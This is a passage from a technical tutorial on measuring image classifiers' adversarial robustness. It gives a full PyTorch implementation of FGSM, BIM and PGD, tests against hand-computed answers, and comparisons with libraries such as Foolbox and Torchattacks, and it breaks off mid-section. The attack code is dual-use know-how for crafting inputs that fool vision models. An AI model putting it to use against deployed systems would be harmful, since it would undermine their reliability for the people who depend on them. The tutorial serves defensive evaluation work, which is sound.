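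One solution is to fix the noise. Addepalli and colleagues, whose defence adds random noise to a network's internal features, used a fixed set of noise vectors when testing restarts. Accuracy then hardly changed, from 54.61% with one run to 54.57% with ten. Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the randomness to check the attack, which is probably faulty if it still fails. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch whether the success rate falls.

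Holding the noise fixed can change the result a lot. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under a version of PGD from AutoAttack, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. Adding a second pattern raised accuracy from 67% to 83%, which also suggests that changing noise made the attack less effective, in which case the 88% is too high.

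An evaluator attacking the random model itself needs a steadier gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging the gradient over n queries at each step instead of averaging the results of n failed attacks. This takes n times as many queries per step and does not always help. When Addepalli and colleagues averaged over 100 noise draws, their model's accuracy was 54.6%, slightly above the 54.0% under the standard attack.

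The evaluator also has to choose among the perturbations from different runs without favoring one that succeeded by chance. A sound method is to classify each candidate many times, keep the one with the highest error rate, and then score it on fresh noise. If the model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on every candidate, this method correctly gives an accuracy of about 90%, while counting any single error as a success for the attack gives 12%.

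Forgetting to put a PyTorch model into evaluation mode also introduces randomness, because dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, stays active. Each restart then lowers the measured accuracy a little further, even if it doesn't find a better perturbation.

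## A complete implementation in PyTorch

FGSM, FGM, BIM and PGD differ only in the norm, the number of steps, the step size and the starting point, so one function can run all of them. The program below uses only PyTorch's tensors and automatic differentiation, plus RobustBench to download test images and models. Its code blocks form a single file when joined in order. Images come in batches of shape (images, colour channels, height, width), with pixel values in [0, 1].

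### Preparing the model

```python
import torch
import torch.nn as nn
import torch.nn.functional as F

INF = float("inf")

class Normalize(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, -1, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, -1, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, x):
        return (x - self.mean) / self.std

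def prepare(network, mean=None, std=None):
    """Return a fixed classifier that accepts pixels in [0, 1]."""
    if mean is not None:
        network = nn.Sequential(Normalize(mean, std), network)
    return network.eval().requires_grad_(False)
```

If a network expects normalised inputs, `prepare` puts the normalisation inside the model. The attack then works on ordinary pixels, and ε is still measured in pixel values. The mean and standard deviation are registered as buffers, so they move to the GPU with the model but stay fixed during training. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* also passes the normalisation to the model's wrapper.

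PyTorch's official FGSM tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), instead normalises the images as they load, so the code has to undo the normalisation, add the perturbation and normalise again. It also takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image. This doesn't affect FGSM, because dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change any signs, but it changes the direction of the FGM step if the colour channels have different standard deviations. The usual CIFAR-10 values are 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, so the change is slight and does much less harm than applying ε directly in normalised units.

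The call to `eval()` changes how batch normalisation and dropout behave. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch. Every forward pass also updates the running averages that the layer uses in evaluation mode, so the attack would gradually alter the model it is testing. Dropout would randomly switch off units. RobustBench's benchmark function warns the user if the model is not in evaluation mode.

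### Computing the input gradient

```python
def score(logits, y):
    """Return the loss of each image and whether the model is wrong."""
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y, reduction="none")
    return loss, logits.argmax(dim=1) != y

def input_gradient(model, x, y):
    x = x.detach().requires_grad_(True)
    loss, wrong = score(model(x), y)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss.sum(), x)
    return g, loss.detach(), wrong
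```

`torch.autograd.grad` returns the gradient with respect to `x` alone. Inkawhich's tutorial instead calls `loss.backward()`, which also computes a gradient for every weight, and the code has to clear these before the next image. In a convolutional network, computing the weight gradients takes about as many multiplications as computing the input gradient, so skipping them roughly halves the computation in the backward pass.

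`x.detach()` separates the current iterate from the steps that produced it. Captum's PGD code also detaches after every step, so that the gradient doesn't depend on earlier steps, according to a comment in the code. Without the detach, code that differentiates with respect to the original image at every step would backpropagate through each earlier clip to the pixel range. PyTorch's clamp has a derivative of zero outside its limits, so a pixel that a step had pushed below 0 or above 1 would get no further gradient and would stay at the limit. If that code also used `backward()` without clearing the stored gradient, PyTorch would add each new gradient to the earlier ones.

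The function adds up the losses of the whole batch before differentiating. In evaluation mode, each image's loss depends on that image alone, so the other terms contribute nothing to its gradient. Write gᵢ for the gradient of image i's own loss:

```
summed loss:    gradient with respect to xᵢ  =  gᵢ
averaged loss:  gradient with respect to xᵢ  =  gᵢ / N     (N images in the batch)

sign(gᵢ / N)           = sign(gᵢ)
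(gᵢ / N) / ‖gᵢ / N‖₂   = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂
```

Torchattacks averages the loss over the batch, which is PyTorch's default. In exact arithmetic this gives the same steps as summing it, but in practice there are two exceptions. The first comes from the constant of 10⁻¹⁰ that Torchattacks adds to the gradient's length before dividing by it under L2. An image whose own gradient has length 10⁻⁹ would get a step of 91% of α from a summed loss, but only 7% from a loss averaged over 128 images. With averaging, the size of the step would therefore depend on the batch size.

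The other exception is underflow, where a number too small for its format becomes zero. The limit is about 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the standard 16-bit format, so the attack should run in 32 bits. Averaging divides every gradient by N, which brings it closer to that limit.

Summing does not prevent every numerical problem. If the correct logit in a ten-class model leads all the others by at least 19, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The loss's derivative with respect to that logit, p(y) − 1, is then zero, so the gradient no longer includes the effect of lowering it. At a lead of about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero and the whole gradient vanishes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) identifies underflow and rounding as key causes of the errors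 that make cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness, and proposes a loss with a scaling factor that minimises these errors.

### Taking a step

```python
def norms(v, p):
    """Return one norm per image, shaped to broadcast over the batch."""
    dims = tuple(range(1, v.dim()))
    return torch.linalg.vector_norm(v, ord=p, dim=dims, keepdim=True)

def step(x, g, alpha, p):
    if p == INF:
        return x + alpha * g.sign()
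    largest = norms(g, INF)
    g = g / largest.masked_fill(largest == 0, 1.0)
    return x + alpha * g / norms(g, 2).clamp_min(1.0)
```

`norms` computes a separate norm for each image, over every dimension except the first. With a batch size of one, as in Inkawhich's tutorial, mistakenly taking one norm over the whole batch would give the same result, so the error would go unnoticed.

The L2 branch divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry before computing its length. Computing the length squares each entry, and the square of 10⁻²⁵ underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so a small but usable gradient could appear to have length zero. After the division, the largest absolute entry of any nonzero gradient is 1, so its length is at least 1. `clamp_min(1.0)` therefore affects only a gradient that is exactly zero, which stays zero and leaves the image unchanged. The code adds no constant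 to the length, so the other steps keep their full size. IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py* shows another common guard in its projection, where any norm below 10⁻¹² is replaced with 10⁻¹².

Captum takes sign steps even under an L2 budget, then projects onto the L2 ball. On a CIFAR-10 image, a sign step of size α has an L2 length of up to √3072 α, or about 55α. With α = 0.05, a step can be more than five times as long as the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A step size that suits the code above would therefore be far too large for Captum, and the two attacks would also move in different directions.

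Skipping gradient normalisation can make an attack fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examined a defence that detects adversarial images. Its developers had tested it with 50 steps of PGD using raw gradients. The steps were too small for the attack to converge, so robust accuracy appeared to be 77%. It fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues normalised the gradients and used 100 steps. They changed both settings at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

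### Projecting and choosing a random start

```python
def project(x_new, x, eps, p):
    """Return the nearest valid image to x_new within the budget around x."""
    delta = x_new - x
    if p == INF:
        return (x + delta.clamp(-eps, eps)).clamp(0, 1)

    high = (norms(delta, 2) / eps).clamp_min(1.0)
    low = torch.ones_like(high)
    for _ in range(20):
        middle = (low + high) / 2
        trial = (x + delta / middle).clamp(0, 1)
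        too_long = norms(trial - x, 2) > eps
        low = torch.where(too_long, middle, low)
        high = torch.where(too_long, high, middle)
    return (x + delta / high).clamp(0, 1)

def random_start(x, eps, p):
    if p == INF:
        delta = eps * (2 * torch.rand_like(x) - 1)
    else:
        n = torch.randn_like(x)
        u = torch.rand_like(norms(x, 2))
        delta = eps * u ** (1 / x[0].numel()) * n / norms(n, 2)
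    return (x + delta).clamp(0, 1)
```

`project` needs the original image `x` as well as the new one because the budget applies to the total change. The L2 branch finds the exact projection by bisecting on a separate divisor for each image. `high` only moves to divisors that make the perturbation short enough, so the returned image stays within the budget, up to rounding error. Deleting the `for` loop turns the function into the scale-then-clip shortcut that most libraries use, which helps when comparing outputs with theirs.

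The budget must be positive, since the L2 branch divides by it. Clean accuracy gives the result at ε = 0.

`random_start` draws uniformly from the L-infinity or L2 ball and clips the result to the pixel range.

### One function for all the attacks

```python
def attack(model, x, y, eps, p, steps, alpha, random=False, runs=1):
    best = x.clone()
    best_loss = x.new_full((len(x),), -INF)
    fooled = torch.zeros_like(y, dtype=torch.bool)

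    def keep(x_t, loss, wrong):
        better = ~fooled & (wrong | (loss > best_loss))
        best[better] = x_t[better]
        best_loss[better] = loss[better]
        fooled[wrong] = True

    for _ in range(runs):
        x_t = random_start(x, eps, p) if random else x
        for _ in range(steps):
            g, loss, wrong = input_gradient(model, x_t, y)
            keep(x_t, loss, wrong)
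            x_t = project(step(x_t, g, alpha, p), x, eps, p)
        with torch.no_grad():
            keep(x_t, *score(model(x_t), y))
    return best
```

The settings determine which attack runs. `p=INF` selects the L-infinity norm and `p=2` the L2 norm.

| Attack | `steps` | `alpha` | `random` | `runs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L-infinity) or FGM (L2) | 1 | ε | False | 1 |
| BIM | more than 1 | a fraction of ε | False | 1 |
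| PGD | more than 1 | a fraction of ε | True | 1 or more |

`keep` stores the iterate with the highest loss until the model misclassifies one. It then keeps that iterate for the rest of the attack, including any later runs.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) returned the last iterate, even when the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. Under the original evaluations, this happened for 23% of the 100 test images on a defence with very noisy gradients and for 33% on a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, though some of the earlier errors on the second defence may have come from the randomness. It did not happen on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, so keeping the best iterate probably matters most when the loss is noisy or the steps are too long.

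With one step, the function compares the original image with the FGSM or FGM image. If the step lowers the loss and the model is still right, the function returns the original. This doesn't change robust accuracy, because the model classifies both images correctly. Returning `x_t` instead of `best` allows a pixel-by-pixel comparison with another library's images.

### Scoring each image

```python
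def robust_accuracy(model, x, y, eps, p, batch=250, **settings):
    survived = []
    for xb, yb in zip(x.split(batch), y.split(batch)):
        xa = attack(model, xb, yb, eps, p, **settings)
        assert norms(xa - xb, p).max() <= eps + 1e-5
        assert xa.min() >= 0 and xa.max() <= 1
        with torch.no_grad():
            clean_right = model(xb).argmax(dim=1) == yb
            attacked_right = model(xa).argmax(dim=1) == yb
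        survived.append((clean_right & attacked_right).cpu())
    survived = torch.cat(survived)
    return survived.float().mean().item(), survived
```

The function returns the overall accuracy and one True or False per image. It classifies the images returned by the attack in a separate forward pass instead of relying on the attack's record of success. If `keep` stored the wrong image, that record could show a success even though the model still classified the returned image correctly. For randomised models, the separate pass also draws fresh noise.

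The assertions check the size of the perturbation and the pixel range. The tolerance of 10⁻⁵ allows for rounding when the code adds a perturbation to an image and then subtracts the image. The assertions also catch NaN values, because any comparison with NaN is false. Without them, a NaN image would usually count as a successful attack. The AutoAttack example that Croce and colleagues give for RobustBench similarly prints the largest perturbation, the number of NaN values, and the highest and lowest pixel values.

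### Which models to test

RobustBench has two suitable CIFAR-10 models to download, `Standard` and `Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10`. Croce and colleagues list both as WideResNet-28-10 networks. With standard training, `Standard` reaches 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. With adversarial training, the L-infinity version of the Wang model reaches 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its developers also trained it on images from a diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

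The same model name refers to different weights under each norm. With `threat_model="L2"`, RobustBench loads a network with 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. The loop below uses the L-infinity version for both norms, so its L2 results should differ from the 83.68%. An evaluator who wants to compare training methods under L2 can add the L2 version as a third model.

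RobustBench models take pixels in [0, 1]. If a network needs normalisation, its `forward` method applies it, so `prepare` should get no mean or standard deviation. Normalising twice would lower clean accuracy, so comparing your result with the clean accuracies listed above is a useful check for this mistake.

RobustBench's website offers more than 80 models, which the package downloads from Google Drive. If a download fails, Croce and colleagues recommend installing the latest version of the package from GitHub. SecML-Torch's *Import Pre-trained Models* also installs RobustBench from GitHub.

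Hugging Face hosts other checkpoints. In *AROID*, TreeLLi provides adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Scissors Effect* provides normally trained ones, including a CIFAR-100 network that needs normalisation added outside the model. It is safer to load files from strangers with `weights_only=True` where possible, because PyTorch's older loading method can run code hidden in a checkpoint.

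For a quick trial, you can use ResNet-20, a small, normally trained network that SecML-Torch's attack tutorial loads through PyTorch's model hub. It does need a mean and standard deviation in `prepare`. `Gowal2021Improving_R18_ddpm_100m` is one of the smaller adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, with 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% under AutoAttack. It has 18 layers and needs about a ninth as many multiplications as WideResNet-28-10.

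### Running the comparison

```python
from robustbench.data import load_cifar10
from robustbench.utils import load_model

device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
x, y = load_cifar10(n_examples=10000)
x, y = x.to(device), y.to(device)

budgets = {
    INF: [1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255],
    2:   [0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0],
}

def attacks(eps):
    return {
        "one step": dict(steps=1, alpha=eps),
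        "BIM": dict(steps=20, alpha=eps / 8),
        "PGD": dict(steps=20, alpha=eps / 8, random=True, runs=5),
    }

results = {}
for name in ["Standard", "Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10"]:
    network = load_model(model_name=name, dataset="cifar10", threat_model="Linf")
    model = prepare(network).to(device)

    with torch.no_grad():
        predicted = torch.cat([model(xb).argmax(dim=1) for xb in x.split(250)])
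    results[name, "clean"] = (predicted == y).cpu()
    print(name, "clean", results[name, "clean"].float().mean().item())

    for p, sizes in budgets.items():
        for eps in sizes:
            for kind, settings in attacks(eps).items():
                torch.manual_seed(0)
                accuracy, survived = robust_accuracy(model, x, y, eps, p, **settings)
                results[name, p, eps, kind] = survived
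                print(name, p, eps, kind, accuracy)

torch.save(results, "results.pt")
```

The step size is a fixed fraction of the budget, ε/8, so twenty steps can cover 2.5ε, enough to cross the ball from a random start. Resetting the seed before each call gives every budget under the same norm the same random directions, scaled to ε, so differences between budgets depend less on the random starting points. Results may still vary slightly between runs because some GPU operations don't always add numbers in the same order.

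The 10,000 stored results per setting take up little space and allow calculations that averages do not. This function combines the three attacks:

```python
def combined_curve(name, p):
    rows = []
    for eps in budgets[p]:
        each_attack = [results[name, p, eps, kind] for kind in attacks(eps)]
        rows.append(torch.stack(each_attack).all(dim=0))
    return torch.stack(rows).int().cumprod(dim=0).float().mean(dim=1)
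```

`all` keeps only the images that survived every attack at a given budget. `cumprod` then multiplies ones and zeros from the smallest budget upwards, so an image that an attack broke at 4/255 also counts as broken at 8/255 and 16/255, and the resulting curve can never rise. Anyone evaluating FGSM itself needs the raw results, which still show when an image fails at 8/255 but survives at 16/255.

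### What the comparison costs

A run of T steps takes T backward passes and T + 1 forward passes per image, the last of them at the final point. Scoring takes two more forward passes, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image. The last two columns give the totals for one model, with 10,000 images and all ten budgets:

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Total forward | Total backward |
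|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4 | 1 | 0.4 million | 0.1 million |
| BIM, 20 steps | 23 | 20 | 2.3 million | 2.0 million |
| PGD, 20 steps, 5 runs | 107 | 100 | 10.7 million | 10.0 million |
| All three | 134 | 121 | 13.4 million | 12.1 million |

The two models together need 26.8 million forward and 24.2 million backward passes. The separate check of clean accuracy adds only 20,000 forward passes. PGD accounts for more than 80% of the total, so the easiest way to reduce it is to cut the number of runs.

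One forward pass through WideResNet-28-10 takes about 5.2 billion multiply-add operations for a CIFAR-10 image, and a backward pass to the input takes about the same number. The full comparison therefore needs about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per model, counting each multiplication and addition separately. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would take about an hour and a half.

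Testing 1,000 images cuts the time by 90%, but a robust accuracy near 67% then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Very small samples are unreliable. Croce and colleagues' example runs two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 images and gets 52% robust accuracy for a model that scores 59.53% on the full leaderboard test. Two attacks cannot break more images than all four on the same sample, so the lower figure must be due mainly to which images were sampled.

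Skipping images that an earlier run has broken also reduces computation. If 67% of the images survive the first PGD run and later runs break hardly any more, five runs take about as much computation as 3.7 full ones. An evaluator who only needs the combined curve can also skip an image at larger budgets once any attack has broken it, but this loses the separate curves for each attack.

Extra passes make attacks stronger, at least up to a point. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 attack implementations with at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored each attack by how close its curve of accuracy against perturbation budget came to the curve for the best combination of all the attacks, which would score 100%. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, FGSM scored about 63% with 20 backward passes, while Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6%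 with 989. Both counts include a search for the smallest successful perturbation budget for each image.

When the number of passes is limited, more random starts can weaken an attack. ART's version of APGD under an L1 budget scored 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could try smaller budgets.

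Attacks that use the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. In the same L-infinity tests, Foolbox's BIM took about 2.5 times as long as the PGD code in AdvLib, another PyTorch library, although both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. One likely reason is that only AdvLib could try a different budget for each image in a batch.

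## Checking the code against exact answers and reference libraries

Most bugs in an attack make the model look more robust than it is, and the program still runs and prints a plausible number. The tests check single functions first, then whole attacks, so an early failure points to a small part of the code. They use the functions from the program above and belong before its comparison loop.

### Finite-difference gradients

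A finite difference measures the slope of the loss without backpropagation. The test moves the image a small distance h along a direction v, then the same distance the other way, and divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. The result should match g·v, where g is the gradient the code computes.

The middle pixel of the three-pixel example has a gradient entry of 0.6944. Raising and lowering that pixel by h = 0.01 gives losses of 0.27031 and 0.25642, and so a slope of 0.6945. A one-sided difference, which compares the brighter image with the original, is less accurate and gives about 0.70.

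```python
import copy

def gradient_check(model, x, y, h=1e-5):
    """Return the computed and the measured slope for each image."""
    twin, x = copy.deepcopy(model).double(), x.double()
    g, _, _ = input_gradient(twin, x, y)
    v = torch.randn_like(x)
    v = v / norms(v, 2)
    with torch.no_grad():
        up, _ = score(twin(x + h * v), y)
        down, _ = score(twin(x - h * v), y)
    return (g * v).sum(dim=(1, 2, 3)), (up - down) / (2 * h)
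```

The function works on a 64-bit copy of the model because 32-bit rounding error can be large relative to the slope. A 32-bit loss near 1 has a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵ after dividing by 2h with h = 0.001. If the gradient has a length of 0.003, its slope along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is typically only 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The ratio of the computed slope to the measured one helps to locate a bug:

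| Computed slope ÷ measured slope | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| −1 | The sign of the loss is reversed, so the attack helps the model |
| About 0.2 on CIFAR-10 | The gradient is with respect to normalised pixels |
| 1/N for a batch of N images | The code averages the loss, which is usually harmless |
| 0, although the measured slope is not | Something between the pixels and the loss blocks the gradient, such as a `detach` |
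| Different on every run | Dropout or another source of randomness is active |

A few small mismatches are normal in a network of rectified linear units, because the two test points can lie on different linear pieces of the loss. They should become rarer as h shrinks.

### Limits, batches and a budget of zero

The assertions in `robust_accuracy` allow a perturbation to exceed ε by 10⁻⁵. Neighbouring 32-bit floats between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding x + δ can shift a pixel value by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. If all 3,072 values shift by that much, the L2 length changes by less than 2 × 10⁻⁶. An excess of 0.001 therefore comes from a bug, most likely projecting around the wrong image or giving the budget in the wrong units.

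Checking only that perturbations stay within the budget will not reveal an attack that is too weak, so the tests also need to check a minimum size. After one FGSM step, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient should have changed by exactly ε, unless it reached 0 or 1. After one FGM step without clipping, each image's perturbation should have an L2 norm of ε. If the norms are much smaller and depend on the batch size, the code is probably computing one norm over the whole batch instead of one per image.

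A more general test for that kind of error is to attack the same images in a batch and then one at a time. BIM should return the same adversarial images both times, apart from rounding. A larger difference means that the images affect one another, either through a norm computed over the whole batch or through batch normalisation in training mode.

With ε = 0 under L-infinity, robust accuracy should equal clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, the code is changing something other than the perturbation. It may be normalising the attacked images twice, pairing images with the wrong labels or leaving dropout on. Under L2, `project` needs a positive budget, so the same check can use ε = 10⁻⁸, a change small enough that 32-bit rounding removes it from most pixels.

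One step of BIM with α = ε should equal FGSM. The program uses the same function for both, so a useful test needs a separate FGSM:

```python
def fgsm(model, x, y, eps):
    g, _, _ = input_gradient(model, x, y)
    return (x + eps * g.sign()).clamp(0, 1)

def last_iterate(model, x, y, eps, p, steps, alpha, start=None):
    x_t = x if start is None else start
    for _ in range(steps):
        g, _, _ = input_gradient(model, x_t, y)
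        x_t = project(step(x_t, g, alpha, p), x, eps, p)
    return x_t
```

`last_iterate` with `steps=1` and `alpha=eps` should agree with `fgsm` to about 10⁻⁷. The test calls `last_iterate` because `attack` may return the original image. A mismatch suggests an error in the step, the projection or the number of iterations. An error in the gradient would affect both functions equally, so this test would miss it.

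### Models with known answers

Two-pixel models allow a comparison with images worked out by hand. The numbers below come from examples in the earlier sections.

```python
class Toy(nn.Module):
    """Two pixels and two classes; the margin is the lead of class 0."""
    def __init__(self, margin):
        super().__init__()
        self.margin = margin

    def forward(self, x):
        m = self.margin(x[:, 0, 0, 0], x[:, 0, 0, 1])
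        return torch.stack([m, torch.zeros_like(m)], dim=1)

def pixels(a, b):
    return torch.tensor([[[[a, b]]]], dtype=torch.float64)

def same(u, v):
    return torch.allclose(u, v, rtol=0, atol=1e-5)

def test_exact_answers():
    y = torch.tensor([0])

    x_new, x = pixels(1.25, 0.10), pixels(0.95, 0.50)
    assert same(project(x_new, x, 0.25, 2), pixels(1.0, 0.25505))

    linear = Toy(lambda a, b: 3 * a - 4 * b)
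    for steps, fraction in [(1, 1), (20, 1/8)]:
        for p, eps, answer in [(INF, 0.08, pixels(0.52, 0.38)),
                               (2,   0.10, pixels(0.54, 0.38))]:
            x_adv = attack(linear, pixels(0.6, 0.3), y, eps, p,
                           steps=steps, alpha=eps * fraction)
            assert same(x_adv, answer)

    curved = Toy(lambda a, b: 0.05 - 0.2 * (a - 0.5) + 0.1 * (b - 0.5)
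                              - 1.5 * (a - 0.5) * (b - 0.5))
    x_adv = attack(curved, pixels(0.5, 0.5), y, 0.2, INF, steps=4, alpha=0.1)
    assert same(x_adv, pixels(0.7, 0.6))
```

The first assertion checks the exact L2 projection. Scaling and then clipping is a valid shortcut, but it returns (1.0, 0.3), which is not the nearest point.

The linear model has a closed-form answer under each norm. Both budgets are too small to flip its prediction, which matters because `attack` keeps the first misclassified image it finds, and that may not be the worst one. If the code takes sign steps under L2, it returns about (0.529, 0.371). The score there is 0.105, barely above the correct 0.1, so an accuracy figure would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. If the single-step result matches the exact answer but the 20-step result doesn't, the projection is probably wrong. Projecting around the current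 image instead of the original lets BIM reach (0.51, 0.39), a change of 0.09 under a budget of 0.08.

Testing on the curved model reveals code that reuses the gradient from the original image. Such code moves along a fixed diagonal, never causes a misclassification and returns (0.6, 0.4), the best point on its path.

PGD needs a looser test under L2. On a linear model with 3,072 pixels, 20 steps of size ε/8 from a uniformly random start produce about 98% of the largest possible drop in the score, and 40 steps produce more than 99.9%. Under L-infinity, the same 20 steps should reach the exact answer from any start.

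### Translating the settings

Toy models cannot show whether the attack works properly on a deep network. The best check for that is a comparison with an established library, with the same settings in both programs. The table lists the names and defaults of the PGD settings in the Foolbox and Torchattacks documentation and in a PyTorch port of CleverHans (IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*). The last column describes Auto-PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module.

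| | Foolbox | Torchattacks | CleverHans port | ART, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | `epsilons`, given in the call | `eps` = 8/255 (L2: 1.0) | `eps`, no default | `eps` = 0.3 |
| Step size | `rel_stepsize` = 0.033 (L2: 0.025), or `abs_stepsize` | `alpha` = 2/255 (L2: 0.2) | `eps_iter`, no default | `eps_step` = 0.1 |
| Steps | `steps` = 40 (L2: 50) | `steps` = 10 | `nb_iter`, no default | `max_iter` = 100 |
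| Random start | `random_start` = True | `random_start` = True | `rand_init` = True | `nb_random_init` = 5 |
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | `loss_type`; by default, the loss of the model's wrapper |
| Pixel range | `bounds` of the model's wrapper | always [0, 1] | `clip_min` and `clip_max`, off by default | `clip_values` of the model's wrapper |

ART's ordinary PGD uses the same names for the budget, step size and number of steps, but calls the number of random starts `num_random_init`.

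ART's default budget of 0.3 is the usual one for MNIST. It equals about 77/255, nearly ten times the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Anyone who lowers it to 8/255 should lower the step size too, because the default step of 0.1 is larger than the full width of the 8/255 ball. The CleverHans port raises an error if the step size is larger than ε.

In Foolbox, either `abs_stepsize=1/255` or `rel_stepsize=1/8` gives α = 1/255 at ε = 8/255. Passing 1/255 as the relative step would shrink every step by a factor of 32.

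The port and ART's Auto-PGD both use the model's predictions as labels if the user supplies none. This affects only the images the model already gets wrong. The attack may cause the model to classify some of them correctly, which can raise plain accuracy on attacked images but not robust accuracy.

A library's attack can differ from the standard attack of the same name. ART's AutoAttack class uses PGD, two versions of APGD, DeepFool and Square Attack by default instead of the standard four attacks, so its results are not comparable with RobustBench's. Torchattacks' R+FGSM takes ten steps by default, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' attack takes a single gradient step. Documentation can also contradict the code. For PGDRS, a version of PGD for randomised smoothing, Torchattacks' description gives a default of 40 steps, but the function signature gives 10.

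### Comparing images pixel by pixel

FGSM and BIM involve no random numbers, so two correct implementations should return almost the same images. This function compares the last iterates under L-infinity:

```python
import foolbox
import torchattacks

def compare(model, x, y, eps, steps, alpha):
    ours = last_iterate(model, x, y, eps, INF, steps, alpha)
    ta = torchattacks.BIM(model, eps=eps, alpha=alpha, steps=steps)(x, y)
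    wrapped = foolbox.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))
    bim = foolbox.attacks.LinfBasicIterativeAttack(abs_stepsize=alpha, steps=steps)
    _, fb, _ = bim(wrapped, x, y, epsilons=eps)
    for name, theirs in [("Torchattacks", ta), ("Foolbox", fb)]:
        gap = (ours - theirs).abs()
        print(name, (gap > 1e-6).float().mean().item(), gap.max().item())
```

It prints the share of pixel values that differ and the largest difference. The comparison should begin with one step and α = ε, which is FGSM, because the pattern of any differences is then easy to read:

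| Where the FGSM images differ | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A few isolated values, by 2ε | Gradient entries close to zero have opposite signs |
| Nearly every value, by the same small amount | The budgets differ, perhaps because one is on the 0–255 scale |
| Only values near 0 or 1 | One program does not clip to the pixel range |
| About half of the values, by 2ε | The gradients are unrelated, as with wrong labels or a different model |
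| Nearly every value, by 2ε | One program reverses the sign of the step |

The isolated differences come from the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If one program computes a gradient entry as 10⁻¹² and another as −10⁻¹², their FGSM steps move that pixel value in opposite directions. This hardly changes the loss, because to first order the effect is 2ε times a number close to zero. Such flips should also be rare. If gradient entries follow a normal distribution and rounding errors are a millionth of its standard deviation, about one sign in 2.5 million flips, or one pixel value per 800 CIFAR-10 images.

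BIM can magnify such a flip because the next gradient depends on where the pixel went. Take two pixels at 0.5, with changes a and b, ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 and the margin

```
m(a, b) = 0.05 + 0.1b - 1.5ab
```

At the original image, the slope in a is zero, so rounding error determines its computed sign. If the computed slope is slightly positive, the attack moves to (−0.1, −0.1) and then to (−0.2, −0.2), where the margin is −0.03 and the model is wrong. If it is slightly negative, the attack moves to (0.1, −0.1), and the slopes there move it back to (0, 0). As long as rounding gives the same sign each time, the attack alternates between these two points, and the model classifies both correctly.

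A gradient of exactly zero is an artificial case, but a deep network's input has thousands of pixel values, and each changed pixel slightly alters the gradient of the others, so differences tend to spread with every step. A sensible test requires near-perfect agreement after one step, allows a growing share of mismatches after that, and checks that nearly all images have the same outcome at the end. L2 steps don't have the sign function's jump, so a small error in the gradient causes only a small error in the step. The projection is a more likely source of disagreement for L2, so the comparison should use `project` without its bisection loop.

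Rounding on a GPU can differ between two runs of the same program, so Torchattacks recommends setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` to get the same adversarial images each time.

### Comparing PGD runs

PGD needs the same starting noise in both programs. Torchattacks draws its L-infinity noise in a single call before it runs the model, so the new code can make the same call after setting the same seed:

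```python
def compare_pgd(model, x, y, eps, steps, alpha):
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    noise = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
    start = (x + noise).clamp(0, 1)
    ours = last_iterate(model, x, y, eps, INF, steps, alpha, start)
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    theirs = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=eps, alpha=alpha, steps=steps)(x, y)
    return (ours - theirs).abs()
```

Both programs have to process the same batch on the same device, or the random numbers will differ.

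This is harder when the libraries draw their random starts from different distributions. Under L2, the CleverHans port draws each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε, then projects the result onto the ball. On a CIFAR-10 image, the change has an L2 norm of about 32ε before projection, so almost every run starts on the ball's surface. A typical L2 start in Torchattacks is only halfway from the original image to the surface.

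If the starts can't match, the next best check is to compare which images each program breaks. Suppose two versions of PGD attack the same 1,000 images:

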